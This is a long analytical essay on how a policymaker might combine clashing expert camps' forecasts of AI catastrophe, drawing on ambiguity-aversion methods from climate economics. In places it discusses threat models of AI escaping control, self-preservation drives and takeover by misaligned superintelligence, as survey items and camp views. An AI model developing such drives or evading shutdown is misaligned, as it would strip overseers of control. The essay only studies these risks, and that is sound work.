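Narayanan and Kapoor fear many of the same harms but think these harms are unlikely to be existential. That dispute may be parametric, since both sides include the same causes and differ mainly over whether the losses could build up until they are irreversible.

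Other people think holding AI back is the greater danger. Some fear that a hostile country will get ahead. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quotes a survey respondent who objected to the United States copying Europe's restrictions while "enemy nations" were overtaking it. Others worry more about losing the cures and wealth that AI might bring, a loss that would not count as an AI catastrophe. They think a delay would lead to more deaths from disease even if no countries were racing.

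People who fear rival countries treat the size of a country's lead in AI as the most important variable, but the other camps leave it out of their accounts for different reasons. MIRI's researchers think a lead is worthless because nobody could control a superintelligence, including whoever built it. Narayanan and Kapoor think countries have little reason to race to deploy unsafe AI, because accidents would mostly hurt their own people. Their analysis also excludes military AI, where people who fear rivals would expect a lead to matter.

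### Evidence from a survey and a podcast

Position papers exaggerate the distance between camps, because people write them to stake out a position. Two studies looked at wider groups.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk. He found two clusters of beliefs, which he�called the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views. The first group tended to think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. The second tended to think that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

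The wording of the statements suggests a structural split, since describing AI as "tools without their own goals" rules out a cause that the escape story depends on. The statistics are weaker evidence, because Field built the clusters from the statements with the strongest correlations, and a single scale running from unworried to worried could produce the same pattern. The professional groups also came closest to agreeing on a premise central to the escape story, that self-preservation drives will emerge. Safety researchers rated it 3.7 on average, and academics and people in industry rated it about 3.4. The groups differed much more on the statement that people can always turn AI off, which safety researchers rated 1.3 on average and academics 2.9.

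Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than from disagreement with its premises. About 63% of his respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same things, such as power and survival. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, reading the arguments ought to change people's views, but the short passages Field assigned hardly changed anyone's. The sample is too limited to settle whether it is the main cause, because only about 10% of the people he emailed responded, those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and the averages for safety researchers are based on about ten people.

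In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied arguments instead of ratings. Their data, since extended to March 2026, come from 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews. Two language models independently broke each guest's reasoning about AI into premises, and a third compared the results and made the final decision. The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from different guests, and had the models find the premises that contradicted each other. They called a contradiction a root if settling another one would not make it disappear.

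| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual (what is or was true) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative (what is good or bad) | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Only a small share of the disagreements concerned definitions. The guests mostly argued about how AI will develop and what effects it will have, and much less about current facts or values. An earlier version of the study, which sorted premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones, also traced the dispute over existential risk to causal premises. Koçak and colleagues summarise the central issue as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact whose makers can anticipate its behaviour, while pessimists tend to see it as a process whose results go beyond what people can foresee.

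A causal dispute is not always structural, however. The researchers compared Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks others overstate the catastrophic risks, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control superintelligence permanently. They found seven contradictions, of which three were roots:

- whether capability will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up;
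- whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones;
- whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies to a risk that allows no second chance.

The first could be a growth rate in a model that both men accept, and the second could be a probability. Only the third is clearly about which kind of model to use. The 40% figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on the structural share of the causal part than as a measure of it. Some disputes about forecasts may also stem from structural ones.

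Views also vary within each camp. Koçak and colleagues catalogued 70 causal mechanisms across the two sides. The most common pessimistic one, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no room for people, appeared in only 14 chains of reasoning, although the guests reached 106 pessimistic conclusions. A single prior for the pessimists therefore averages over many different models.

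The sample consists of people one host chose to interview. Most of the pairs never debated each other, and some of the contradictions might have disappeared if they had. The language models also had to infer premises that guests left unstated, including about 40% of the evaluative and definitional ones, so the study could have missed conflicts over values and concepts. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation, but they did not check the later sorting of disputes. Koçak and colleagues take some reassurance from the Forecasting Research Institute's months-long exchange between concerned and sceptical forecasters, which also revealed little moral conflict.

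### One set of states for every camp

The decision rules from climate economics compare the value of a policy across models, so that value has to mean the same thing in each. The usual way to ensure this is a common state space, Ω. A state, ω, describes one way the future could turn out, in enough detail to fix everything the planner cares about. If p_θ(ω | a) is the probability that camp θ gives to state ω under policy a, and u(ω) is the utility of that state, the policy's expected utility according to the camp is

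EU_θ(a) = Σ p_θ(ω | a) u(ω), summed over all states in Ω.

A planner can use maxmin or the smooth rule only if every camp assigns probabilities to the same states under the same policies, and the planner values those states on one scale.

A headline estimate of the risk from AI leaves out much of the distribution behind it. The policy-conditional probability p(a, θ) is the sum of p_θ(ω | a) over the states that count as a catastrophe, and very different distributions can have the same sum. Grey and Segerie count extinction, permanent disempowerment and an unremovable totalitarian regime as existential risks, so the same estimate could come mostly from any one of the three.

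Suppose camp A thinks there is an 8% chance that AI escapes and kills everyone, and a 2% chance that a small group uses obedient AI to establish a permanent tyranny. Camp B reverses the two figures. A government is considering a law that would confine advanced AI to a few licensed laboratories. Both camps agree that the law would cut the chance of escape by three quarters, because a few laboratories are easier to monitor, but would double the chance of tyranny, because it would concentrate power.

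| | Escape | Tyranny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A, no law | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| Camp A, with the law | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Camp B, no law | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| Camp B, with the law | 0.5% | 16% | 16.5% |

The two camps agree about how the law would affect each danger, but one expects it to lower the overall risk and the other expects it to raise it. A planner who asked each camp only for its current estimate would hear "10%" twice and miss this ambiguity. The planner could also overestimate how much camps disagree about the law. Two camps with estimates of 20% and 2% would both expect it to cut the risk by three quarters if both were thinking only of escape.

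A single number for existential risk leaves out even more of the normal technology camp's view, because most of the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor expect from restricting AI, such as a more concentrated market, would not count as existential. They also decline to give probabilities and describe only what they see as the median outcome, so an analyst would have to invent any distribution attributed to them.

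Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", which means that a catastrophe in which superintelligence escapes is not well enough defined to have a probability. They think power over the environment is what matters, and that people working with AI can increase their own power along with AI's. An analyst could enter their probability of the catastrophe as zero, and the formula would still work, but neither zero nor any other probability would represent their objection.

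Better definitions can solve part of this problem. Field surveyed people about AI systems that are better at scientific research than the best human scientists, and researchers can check whether such systems exist. Both sides also talk about capability, power and loss of control, so an analyst could ask each how likely AI systems are to override human decisions on a catastrophic scale. The analyst would not have to assume that intelligence can be ranked along a single dimension.

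Even when the camps agree on an event, a planner still has to decide whose probability to believe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, distinguishes three ways to persuade a sceptic of a probability. A forecaster can count similar past events, derive the figure from a trusted theory, or appeal to personal judgement backed by a good record. All three rely on some shared assumptions, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI catastrophe has neither similar past events nor a trusted theory. They conclude that governments should not base policy on these numbers. A defender of sets of priors can reply that the method exists for cases where no single number deserves trust, but that reply works only if each camp can supply its own full set of numbers.

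### Whether the truth lies in the set

Even if the camps agreed on a list of states and each gave a complete distribution over it, a planner would still need some reason to think that one of the distributions was right. In his work on decision theory around 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald assumed that the true distribution belonged to a given family of possible distributions. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem does not need this assumption, but a planner who fills the set with other people's models does. Maxmin guarantees that a policy will do at least as well, on average, as its worst case in the set only when the true distribution is no worse for the policy than that case, and a distribution outside the set may be worse.

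Climate scientists face this problem too, usually in a milder form. If every model leaves out the collapse of ice cliffs, all of them may predict too little sea-level rise. But sea level is still one of their outputs, so only the probabilities assigned to its possible values are wrong. A cautious scientist can therefore widen the predicted range without knowing what is missing.

With AI, the list of states may be incomplete. Narayanan and Kapoor compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like but could not have predicted electricity or computers. No camp can assign a probability to an outcome that nobody has described, and a planner cannot say how good or bad it would be. Adding a state called "something else" lets the camps assign a probability, but the planner still cannot say how good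 or bad that state would be. If the planner treats it as a disaster, a maxmin policy may depend entirely on how each option affects the chance of a disaster nobody knows anything about. In their newsletter essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make the related argument that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, or how large the risk would be in that case.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a partial answer by distinguishing "hard calls", such as how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, from "easy calls", such as whether it would. Someone playing a strong chess program cannot predict its moves but can predict the result. Similarly, MIRI argues that there is no need to list the goals an AI might have, because most would be incompatible with human survival. If that is right, one broad state, "misaligned superintelligence, everyone dies", covers many futures that nobody has imagined.

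The shortcut of predicting an outcome without describing the path to it works in chess because chess has fixed rules and only three results. It would work for AI if nearly all the undescribed paths led to the same outcome, which the other camps dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the same ignorance by recommending resilience, which they argue should help whatever happens. That recommendation has a similar weakness, because the wide access to powerful AI it includes would not help against the danger MIRI expects.

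### Structure as a switch

A modeller can reply that structural disagreement is really disagreement about parameters, because one large model can include every camp's variables and use switches to turn parts of it on or off. Van der Ploeg and Rezai did this for the effect of new emissions.

For AI, let s be 1 if highly capable systems can gain dangerous power despite ordinary safeguards, and 0 if they cannot. Let q be the chance that such a system would then cause a catastrophe. The risk through this channel is sq. MIRI is almost certain that s is 1 and that q is high, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that s is probably 0. In these terms, the camps disagree about the value of a quantity, much as climate scientists disagree about climate sensitivity.

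Narayanan and Kapoor describe the dispute in much the same way. They compare catastrophic misalignment to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if, as in this case, research might show that the true risk is zero.

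They also fill in part of the table that a planner would need. They think that keeping powerful AI in few hands might help contain a superintelligence but would worsen the dangers of normal technology, and that spreading open AI models would do the reverse. This gives the direction of each policy's effect under both settings of the switch. The rules for ambiguity also require the size of each effect, so each camp would have to estimate what its opponents' policy would achieve if those opponents were right. The camps can make such estimates only if they agree on what it would mean for the switch to be on.

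A Lawfare reviewer reduced the case in Yudkowsky and Soares's book to three open questions: how hard it is to align AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The first two could each be expressed as a probability, but the third is harder to reduce to one because it covers everything the other camps care about, including how fast AI spreads, how institutions respond and which countries are ahead.

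The switches also interact. Grey and Segerie expect most real dangers to combine several causes, as when competition pushes a company to release a system before anyone has tested it properly. A modeller therefore cannot add one camp's probability of escape to another's probability of tyranny. Ten switches allow 1,024 combinations, and most of these have few or no serious adherents, so no camp can supply their probabilities. Some researchers have still tried to draw a single causal model for several camps.

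The approach works best for a dispute like the one between LeCun and Yampolskiy over whether well-behaved AI systems could restrain rogue ones. Both men understand the question, each could estimate what a policy would do if the other were right, and they agree that extinction would be terrible. The approach is less useful for a danger that no camp has thought of. The large model would have no switch for that danger, so it would put the risk at zero when every known switch was off.

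## When policy changes the risk and forecasts change policy

A model that covers every camp would also have to cover the government using it, because AI policy may change how dangerous AI becomes. Economists call a risk endogenous if its probability depends on what decision makers do, or on how others react to them. This can look like a basic difference from climate change, since nobody's decisions affect how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide. But endogeneity can mean at least three things, and they cause very different amounts of trouble:

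- Policy effects: a policy raises or lowers the probability of catastrophe. A safety law might lower it by making developers test their systems.
- Responses by others: rival developers and governments change what they do because of the policy. They might copy the law, or use the delay to get ahead.
- Reactions to forecasts: people change what they do because of a published estimate, and the estimate then turns out wrong, or comes true, because they believed it.

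Policy effects on their own break nothing. The policy-conditional probability p(a, θ) already includes the policy, a. Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, use it for events such as the collapse of a major Atlantic current. In their model, society pays today to cut emissions by an amount a, which makes a catastrophe less likely later. If future income is w, the catastrophe would cost L and v is utility, expected utility in the future under model θ is

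p(a, θ) v(w − L) + (1 − p(a, θ)) v(w).

Berger and colleagues then apply the smooth ambiguity rule to these values. Economists call this kind of action self-protection because it makes a loss less likely, whereas self-insurance, such as building sea walls, makes the loss smaller.

Responses by others make p(a, θ) harder to estimate, because a camp has to predict how its rivals will behave as well as how AI will. That prediction then becomes part of p(a, θ). Reactions to forecasts are harder to handle, because an analyst could calculate a probability correctly and then make it wrong by publishing it.

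### States that do not depend on acts

In Savage's theory, a decision maker chooses an act. A state describes everything relevant that the decision maker does not control, and the act and the state together determine the consequence. Probabilities belong to the states, so they have to be the same whichever act the decision maker chooses.

Ignoring this requirement can lead to absurd advice. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100, a preventive policy costs 5, and a planner uses "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" as the states. If there is a catastrophe, the planner loses 105 with the policy and 100 without it. If there is none, the planner loses 5 with the policy and nothing without it. Doing nothing is better in both states, so it seems the planner should never adopt the policy, even if it would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5%.

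One fix is to define states by how the world would respond to each policy. If the policy never causes a catastrophe, there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe with or without it, a 15% chance of one only without it, and an 80% chance of none either way. The policy does not change these probabilities, and the planner can see that it is worth up to 15. The drawback is that the number of states doubles with each added policy, so five policies give 32 combinations of "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". Nobody can observe which combination was true, because the planner can try only one policy.

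The alternative is to let the probabilities depend on the act. Athanassoglou and Bosetti (2014), in *Setting environmental policy when experts disagree*, call these action-dependent beliefs and note that they are unusual in formal decision theory but common in applied decision analysis. They rely on a 2007 theorem by the economist Wojciech Olszewski. In his framework, each option is a set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), and the decision maker ranks these sets without using states of the world.

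Athanassoglou and Bosetti say that the smooth rule does not directly apply to their problem, because its usual foundation assumes that actions do not change the ambiguous probabilities. Berger and colleagues use the rule with action-dependent probabilities anyway. The two positions can be reconciled if the planner defines each state by how the world would respond to every policy. This description is more cumbersome, but some distribution over these states reproduces whatever probabilities a camp assigns under each policy, so each camp's p(a, θ) can count as an ordinary prior.

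### Fourteen experts on solar power

Athanassoglou and Bosetti wanted to know how much the European Union should spend on solar research when experts disagree about what the money would achieve. In 2010 and 2011, researchers on the ICARUS project had asked 16 leading European experts what solar electricity would cost in 2030. The experts answered for three levels of EU spending: the level at the time, about $165 million every five years; 50% more; and twice as much. For each level, they gave the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the cost, and the probability that it would fall below certain thresholds, such as the projected cost of power from fossil fuels. Two experts' answers violated the laws of probability, which left 14 distributions for each level of spending.

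An economic model supplied the value of each possible cost to Europe. Solar power was worth nothing extra above 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, about $4 billion at 7.5 cents and $51 billion at 5.5 cents. Athanassoglou and Bosetti subtracted the cost of the research, then calculated the expected payoff for different weightings of the experts. They started with equal weights and let the planner depart from them by up to a chosen distance, b. Within that distance, they found the weights that gave the lowest and highest expected payoffs, V_min and V_max. The value of spending r is then

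V(r) = α V_min(r) + (1 − α) V_max(r),

where α measures the planner's pessimism. If α is 1 and b is large enough to allow any weights, this is the maxmin rule.

| EU research spending | Equal weights | Worst case, any weights | Best case, any weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current level | $1.4 billion | −$3.7 billion | $22.7 billion |
| 50% more | $7.8 billion | −$5.5 billion | $33.3 billion |
| Twice as much | about $20 billion | −$7.4 billion | $70.9 billion |

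In each worst case, Europe loses everything it spends, because at least one expert saw almost no chance of a useful fall in cost. Doubling the budget was still the best choice unless the planner was both very pessimistic and willing to ignore most of the experts. The 50% increase was never the best choice. More spending narrowed the disagreement about costs but widened the range of payoffs, since small differences in cost matter more when solar power is cheap.

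The recommendation depended partly on who took part. Three of the experts disagreed so much with the rest that a planner who listened only to them would never choose to double the budget. Athanassoglou and Bosetti also warn that staying close to equal weights can be a mistake. In their example, one expert is sure that a tank of water is freezing, another is sure that it is boiling, and one of them must be right. Weights near 50:50 then exclude both views that could be true. A planner who split the weight evenly between a worried AI camp and a sceptical one could make the same mistake.

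The solar study handles policy effects well but leaves out most responses by others. It counts only the benefits to Europe, ignores the spread of the technology to other countries, and assumes no carbon policy. Athanassoglou and Bosetti consider these assumptions conservative because they are more likely to understate the value of the research than to exaggerate it. An analyst of AI policy could not call it conservative to ignore other countries, because a rival's response might turn a helpful policy into a harmful one.

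### Why an overall estimate of AI doom is the wrong input

The solar experts gave a separate distribution for each policy. People who state their probability of an AI catastrophe, often called "p(doom)", usually give one number. To arrive at it, they have to guess what governments will do. If P_θ(a) is the probability that camp θ gives to policy a being adopted, its overall estimate is

P_θ(catastrophe) = Σ_a P_θ(a) p(a, θ).

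This mixes a forecast of politics with a view of the hazard, and a planner cannot recover either from the total. Suppose two experts both think there is a 50% chance of strong policy:

| | With strong policy | Without it | Overall estimate | Effect of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 2% | 38% | 20% | 36 points |
| Expert 2 | 19% | 21% | 20% | 2 points |

If a catastrophe would do 100 units of damage, strong policy is worth up to 36 units according to expert 1 and up to 2 according to expert 2. A planner who asked only for overall estimates would think the experts agreed.

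Overall estimates can also make experts appear to disagree about the risk under each policy when they agree. Suppose another two experts both accept expert 1's figures of 2% with strong policy and 38% without it, but one thinks strong policy is 90% likely and the other 10%. Their overall estimates are 5.6% and 34.4%. The lower estimate might persuade a government that strong policy is unnecessary, even though it is low only because the expert expects the government to adopt strong policy.

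The overall estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's worried and sceptical groups have this problem. MIRI's much higher figure is conditional on governments failing to act, so comparing it with the groups' estimates somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. Some forecasters have estimated AI risk under two policy scenarios, and those estimates are much more useful to a planner.

Even a conditional estimate can mislead if the question is badly worded. Governments may be more likely to adopt strong policy after alarming incidents, so its adoption could be a sign that AI is dangerous. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or fairly safe. Strong policy cuts the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 20% if AI is very dangerous and from 4% to 2% if it is fairly safe. Governments adopt it 90% of the time in the dangerous case and 10% of the time in the safe one. The risk is then 18.2%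 when governments adopt the policy and 7.6% when they don't, even though the policy halves the risk in both cases. A planner needs to know what the risk would be if the government adopted the policy now, for whatever reason, and what it would be otherwise. In this example, it is 11% with the policy and 22% without it.

### Climate scenarios without probabilities

Climate risk as a whole depends on policy too, because the chance of 4°C of warming depends heavily on future emissions. Climate sensitivity does not depend on policy or emissions. The IPCC lists future emissions and climate sensitivity as separate sources of uncertainty, and scientists usually assign probabilities to climate sensitivity but use scenarios for emissions.

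The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) contains 40 scenarios based on four storylines about population, economic growth and technology. In one storyline, the world economy grows quickly and regions become more alike. In another, regions remain largely separate, technology spreads slowly and the population keeps rising. None of the scenarios included explicit policies to limit emissions. The IPCC described them as equally sound and gave them no probabilities.

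The climate scientist Stephen Schneider disagreed with this approach. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), he argued that combating global warming has to begin with an assessment of how likely it is. Critics wanted to know, for example, how likely emissions in 2100 were to exceed the 30 billion tonnes of carbon in one of the high scenarios. They also feared that policymakers would make up their own probabilities if experts gave none. Parson, Burkett and colleagues (2007), in *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report for the US government, confirm that many people who used the scenarios did this, some by counting scenarios and others by spreading the probability evenly over the whole range.

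The scenario authors replied that "equally sound" meant each scenario deserved serious attention, not that all were equally likely. Nebojsa Nakicenovic, the lead author of the IPCC report, and three other researchers later made a broader defence in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004). The paper argues that the usual method, in which experts agree on probabilities and then rank policies, suits well-defined problems but works badly when people disagree about the models, the probabilities and the values at stake. It proposes starting with a policy and searching thousands of simulated futures for those in which the policy does poorly. Policymakers can then ask how likely those futures would have to be before another policy looked better. Lempert and colleagues admit that this approach is in many ways more subjective, because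 somebody has to choose the models, the range of futures and the policies to compare.

Parson and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They find the case for probabilities strongest when a scenario amounts to one number, such as emissions in 2100, and weakest when it is a complex story about society. It is hard to say where one such story ends and the next begins, so it is unclear what a probability would apply to. They think the IPCC scenarios' critics and their authors disagreed partly because the scenarios began as stories but most people used only the numbers. The futures that AI camps describe are still mostly stories.

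Another objection to probabilities is that people respond to them. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, call this reflexive human behaviour and consider it "largely intractable" for prediction. Forecasts don't change how clouds behave, but a forecast of high emissions may lead governments to cut them. Dessai and Hulme see more promise in combining scenarios with conditional probabilities, which means choosing an emissions path and giving the probabilities of different amounts of warming along it.

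Parson and colleagues propose that users of a forecast treat other people's decisions as uncertainties and their own decisions as options to compare. A port manager planning for rising seas has no control over global emissions and can reasonably ask for a forecast that includes likely climate policy. A government deciding on climate policy cannot reasonably ask for the same forecast, because that policy is its own decision. If analysts leave out high emissions because they expect strict policy, and the government then uses their work to decide that strict policy is unnecessary, its conclusion contradicts their assumption. Relying on the 5.6% estimate of AI risk is the same mistake.

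A national government has to treat other countries' policies as uncertainties when it sets domestic policy, but some of those policies become options when it negotiates a treaty. A planner may therefore need one set of p(a, θ) for a domestic AI law and another for an international agreement.

Researchers still mostly use scenarios without probabilities. Van Vuuren (2026) describes the new set for the next phase of CMIP, the main comparison of climate models. It includes high, medium and low levels of climate change, and the medium level follows current policy. According to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*, the highest emissions are lower than in earlier sets, but warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because of uncertainty about the climate itself. Keeping emissions scenarios separate from that uncertainty is useful because it lets researchers revise their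 view of emissions without changing their estimates of climate sensitivity. A forum post, *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7*, attributes much of the reduction to climate policy and cheap technology. Earlier warnings may have encouraged both, but it is hard to say how much.

Some researchers now assign probabilities to emissions policy. In *Climate scenarios with probabilities via maximum entropy and indirect elicitation*, Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2026) start from economists' estimates of the harm a tonne of carbon dioxide does. They translate these into probabilities of future policies, adjusting for how far governments fall short of what economists recommend. They published this in a journal for asset managers, who can use such probabilities without contradiction because they do not set climate policy.

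### Separating the hazard from policy in an AI race

AI analysts could try to copy the climate scientists by treating the behaviour of AI developers as the equivalent of emissions. Let x describe how developers behave, including how fast they work and how much testing they do. Let h_θ(x) be the probability of catastrophe according to camp θ if they behave that way. Then

p(a, θ) = Σ_x P_θ(x | a) h_θ(x).

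The first factor is a forecast of how developers would behave under policy a, and the second is the hazard. Each camp could estimate the hazard for each behaviour on an agreed list, much as climate modellers run their models on an agreed list of emissions paths.

A simple race shows what this achieves. Two developers in different countries are trying to build the same powerful system, and only the first to finish matters. A system built in a hurry has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one built carefully has a 4% chance. With no law, both developers hurry, and the risk is 20%. One country is considering a law that would make its own developer work carefully. The result depends on the rival:

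| Rival's response to the law | Chance that the careful domestic developer wins | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the same law | Does not matter | 4% |
| Carries on as before | 75% | 8% |
| Invests more to take the lead | 25% | 16% |
| Invests more and cuts further corners, raising its own hazard to 30% | 25% | 23.5% |

The law could cut the risk by four fifths or make it worse. Camps that agreed completely about the technology could still disagree about the law. If they estimated behaviour and hazard separately, they would see that their dispute was about how the rival would behave. Evidence on past regulation and arms races might help with that question.

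However, the separation is less clear than in climate science. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same whoever emits it, but there is no agreed unit for how carefully a developer works. Policy could also lead developers to use different methods, which would change the hazard itself. In this respect, the hazard is more like the cost of solar power than climate sensitivity. An analyst could include the methods in x, but the list of behaviours would soon be too long for any camp to work through.

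The hazard can also affect behaviour. Suppose hurrying raises a developer's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, and the developer values a win at 100 and a catastrophe at −200. If it believes hurrying adds 16 points to the risk of catastrophe, it expects to gain 25 and lose 32, so it slows down. If it believes hurrying adds only 2 points, it expects to lose 4, so it hurries. A camp's prediction about the race therefore depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is and on whether it thinks developers know. In doubting such a race, Narayanan and Kapoor assume that countries recognise how much an accident would hurt them. Someone who thinks developers badly underestimate the danger would expect a race even if the true hazard were high.

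In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and can skimp on safety to finish sooner. They found that the danger increases as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In their model, a rule requiring developers to disclose their progress could therefore increase the risk, even if it changed nothing else about how they built AI.

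### Forecasts that change their own accuracy

If information about a race can change the race, a forecast can too. In 2020, the computer scientist Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for predictions that influence what they predict. They call a predictive model stable if it is still the best fit to the data after people have reacted to it.

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 30% if nobody takes precautions, and that publishing an estimate of f percent leads people to reduce it to

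r(f) = 30 − f/2.

Suppose a risk is 30% without a warning, and each percentage point in a published forecast lowers it by half a point. Publishing a forecast of 30% would then reduce the risk to 15%. Critics might call the forecast twice as high as it should have been, although it was correct about what would have happened without the warning. Only a forecast of 20% would remain accurate after publication. The forecaster could find it by correcting the estimate repeatedly, from 30% to 15%, then 22.5%, and so on. If each point in the forecast lowered the risk by more than one point, each correction would overshoot by more than the last.

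Here an exaggerated forecast would be safer than an accurate one. Publishing 40% would reduce the risk to 10%, so a forecaster who cared more about safety than accuracy would have a reason to exaggerate. Readers who suspected this would discount the estimate, and a planner could no longer assume that a camp's published numbers reflected its real beliefs.

Sometimes no single estimate can be accurate. Suppose a government will ban advanced AI if the published risk is at least 10%, and the true risk is 2% with a ban and 20% without one. Any estimate of 10% or more triggers the ban and is then too high, while any lower estimate leads to no ban and is then too low. The conditional forecast, "2% with a ban and 20% without", is correct whatever the government decides. Asking for p(a, θ) therefore removes the part of the problem caused by the planner's own reaction.

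Holding policy fixed doesn't stop others from reacting to a forecast. Suppose developers take a published risk of 10% or more as a sign that their rivals are being reckless, and hurry in response. If the risk is 20% when they hurry and 2% when they don't, a published forecast of either 20% or 2% would be accurate. A planner would then have to treat publication as part of the policy and compare the risk with and without it.

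Parson and colleagues doubt that such effects matter much for global emissions. A forecast would have to influence its readers strongly, and those readers would have to influence emissions strongly, which is unlikely when billions of people contribute to them. It is easier for a forecast's readers to have a strong influence on AI, because a few companies and governments control the most advanced systems. Whether forecasts would influence those readers strongly is less certain, since developers have kept building more capable systems while prominent researchers published high estimates of the risk.

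Leaving out probabilities would not prevent these reactions, because a vivid story can influence people too. In 2003, consultants wrote a deliberately extreme scenario of abrupt climate change for a planning office in the US Department of Defense, without saying how likely it was. A British newspaper claimed to have obtained the report secretly and used it to criticise American climate policy. Other newspapers suggested the government had suppressed it. Parson and colleagues think keeping such work secret is counterproductive, and suggest presenting extreme scenarios alongside several moderate ones.

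## When ambiguity aversion favours more caution, and when it does not

Once each camp has estimated the risk from AI under each policy, a planner can apply the decision rules from climate economics to those estimates. In climate economics, ambiguity aversion usually favours deeper cuts in emissions. But a planner who dislikes ambiguity will not necessarily choose a stricter AI policy than one who averages the camps' estimates, because none of the rules includes a preference for safety itself. Ambiguity-averse planners prefer policies whose expected utility varies less between models, and a safety policy can make it vary more.

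### The condition behind the climate result

In the earlier two-model example, action helped more under the model with the worse outlook. Acting therefore shrank the gap between the models from 16 points to 3, so ambiguity aversion made the planner willing to pay more to act.

Millner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose that abatement has diminishing returns in every model and that, at every level of abatement, a little more does more good in the models with lower expected utility. Then greater ambiguity aversion raises the best level of abatement. If a little more abatement instead does less good in the models with lower expected utility, greater ambiguity aversion lowers the best level.

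A planner who averages the models keeps cutting emissions until the average gain from a further cut is zero. At that point, some models still show a gain and others show a loss. Ambiguity aversion shifts weight towards the models with low expected utility, so the planner cuts further if those models show a gain and less if they show a loss.

Millner and colleagues expect the first pattern in climate policy, because a model that assigns a high probability to high climate sensitivity predicts both a poorer future and a larger benefit from abatement. But they say that only evidence can settle which pattern holds, if either does. Their condition is also strict, because the models must stay in the same order at every level of abatement.

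Berger and colleagues replace this condition with a simpler one for catastrophes. They measure model disagreement by the variance of the models' probabilities at a given level of abatement:

σ²(a) = Var_θ[p(a, θ)].

If a model's probability p changes at the rate p′ as abatement rises, the variance of p across models changes at the rate 2 Cov_θ(p, p′). The variance falls when abatement tends to reduce p faster in the more pessimistic models. The models' ranking by p can change as long as this tendency holds overall.

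Berger and colleagues' main result applies most directly to constant absolute ambiguity aversion, in which adding the same amount to every model's expected utility never changes the planner's choice. The earlier exponential function, φ(x) = −e^(−αx), has this property. They conclude that such a planner abates more than an averager if abatement reduces disagreement among the models, and less if abatement increases it. If ambiguity aversion instead weakens as expected utility rises, the planner has an additional reason to protect the future and abates more even when disagreement is constant. If it strengthens, the planner abates less when disagreement is constant.

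With two models, the variance always points the right way. With three or more, it is reliable only when ambiguity aversion is mild, although Berger and colleagues state their result without that limit. Suppose three camps have equal weight and a catastrophe would cost 100:

| | No policy | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Camp A | 20% | 18% |
| Camp B | 16% | 8% |
| Camp C | 2% | 2% |

The policy reduces the variance by about a quarter. A planner who averages across the camps would pay up to 3.3 for it, and one using the exponential φ with α = 0.1 would pay slightly more (3.6). But the limit falls to 2.2 at α = 0.5 and to 2 under maxmin, because strong ambiguity aversion puts nearly all the weight on camp A, which thinks the policy would achieve little.

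### Expert estimates of an Atlantic collapse

Berger and colleagues tested their condition on the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries heat north. In 2007, the climate scientist Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues published interviews that asked 12 leading experts for the probability that the circulation would collapse, or that its collapse would become inevitable, at different levels of global warming by 2100. Zickfeld's team defined a collapse as a loss of more than 90% of the circulation's strength.

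One expert did not answer, and three gave essentially no chance of collapse at any level of warming. For warming of 2°C above the temperature in 2000, four experts gave a probability of at least 5%. For 4°C, three gave at least 40%. For 6°C, two gave 90%, while five of the eleven gave less than 10%. The experts therefore disagree less at lower levels of warming, which makes ambiguity aversion favour abatement.

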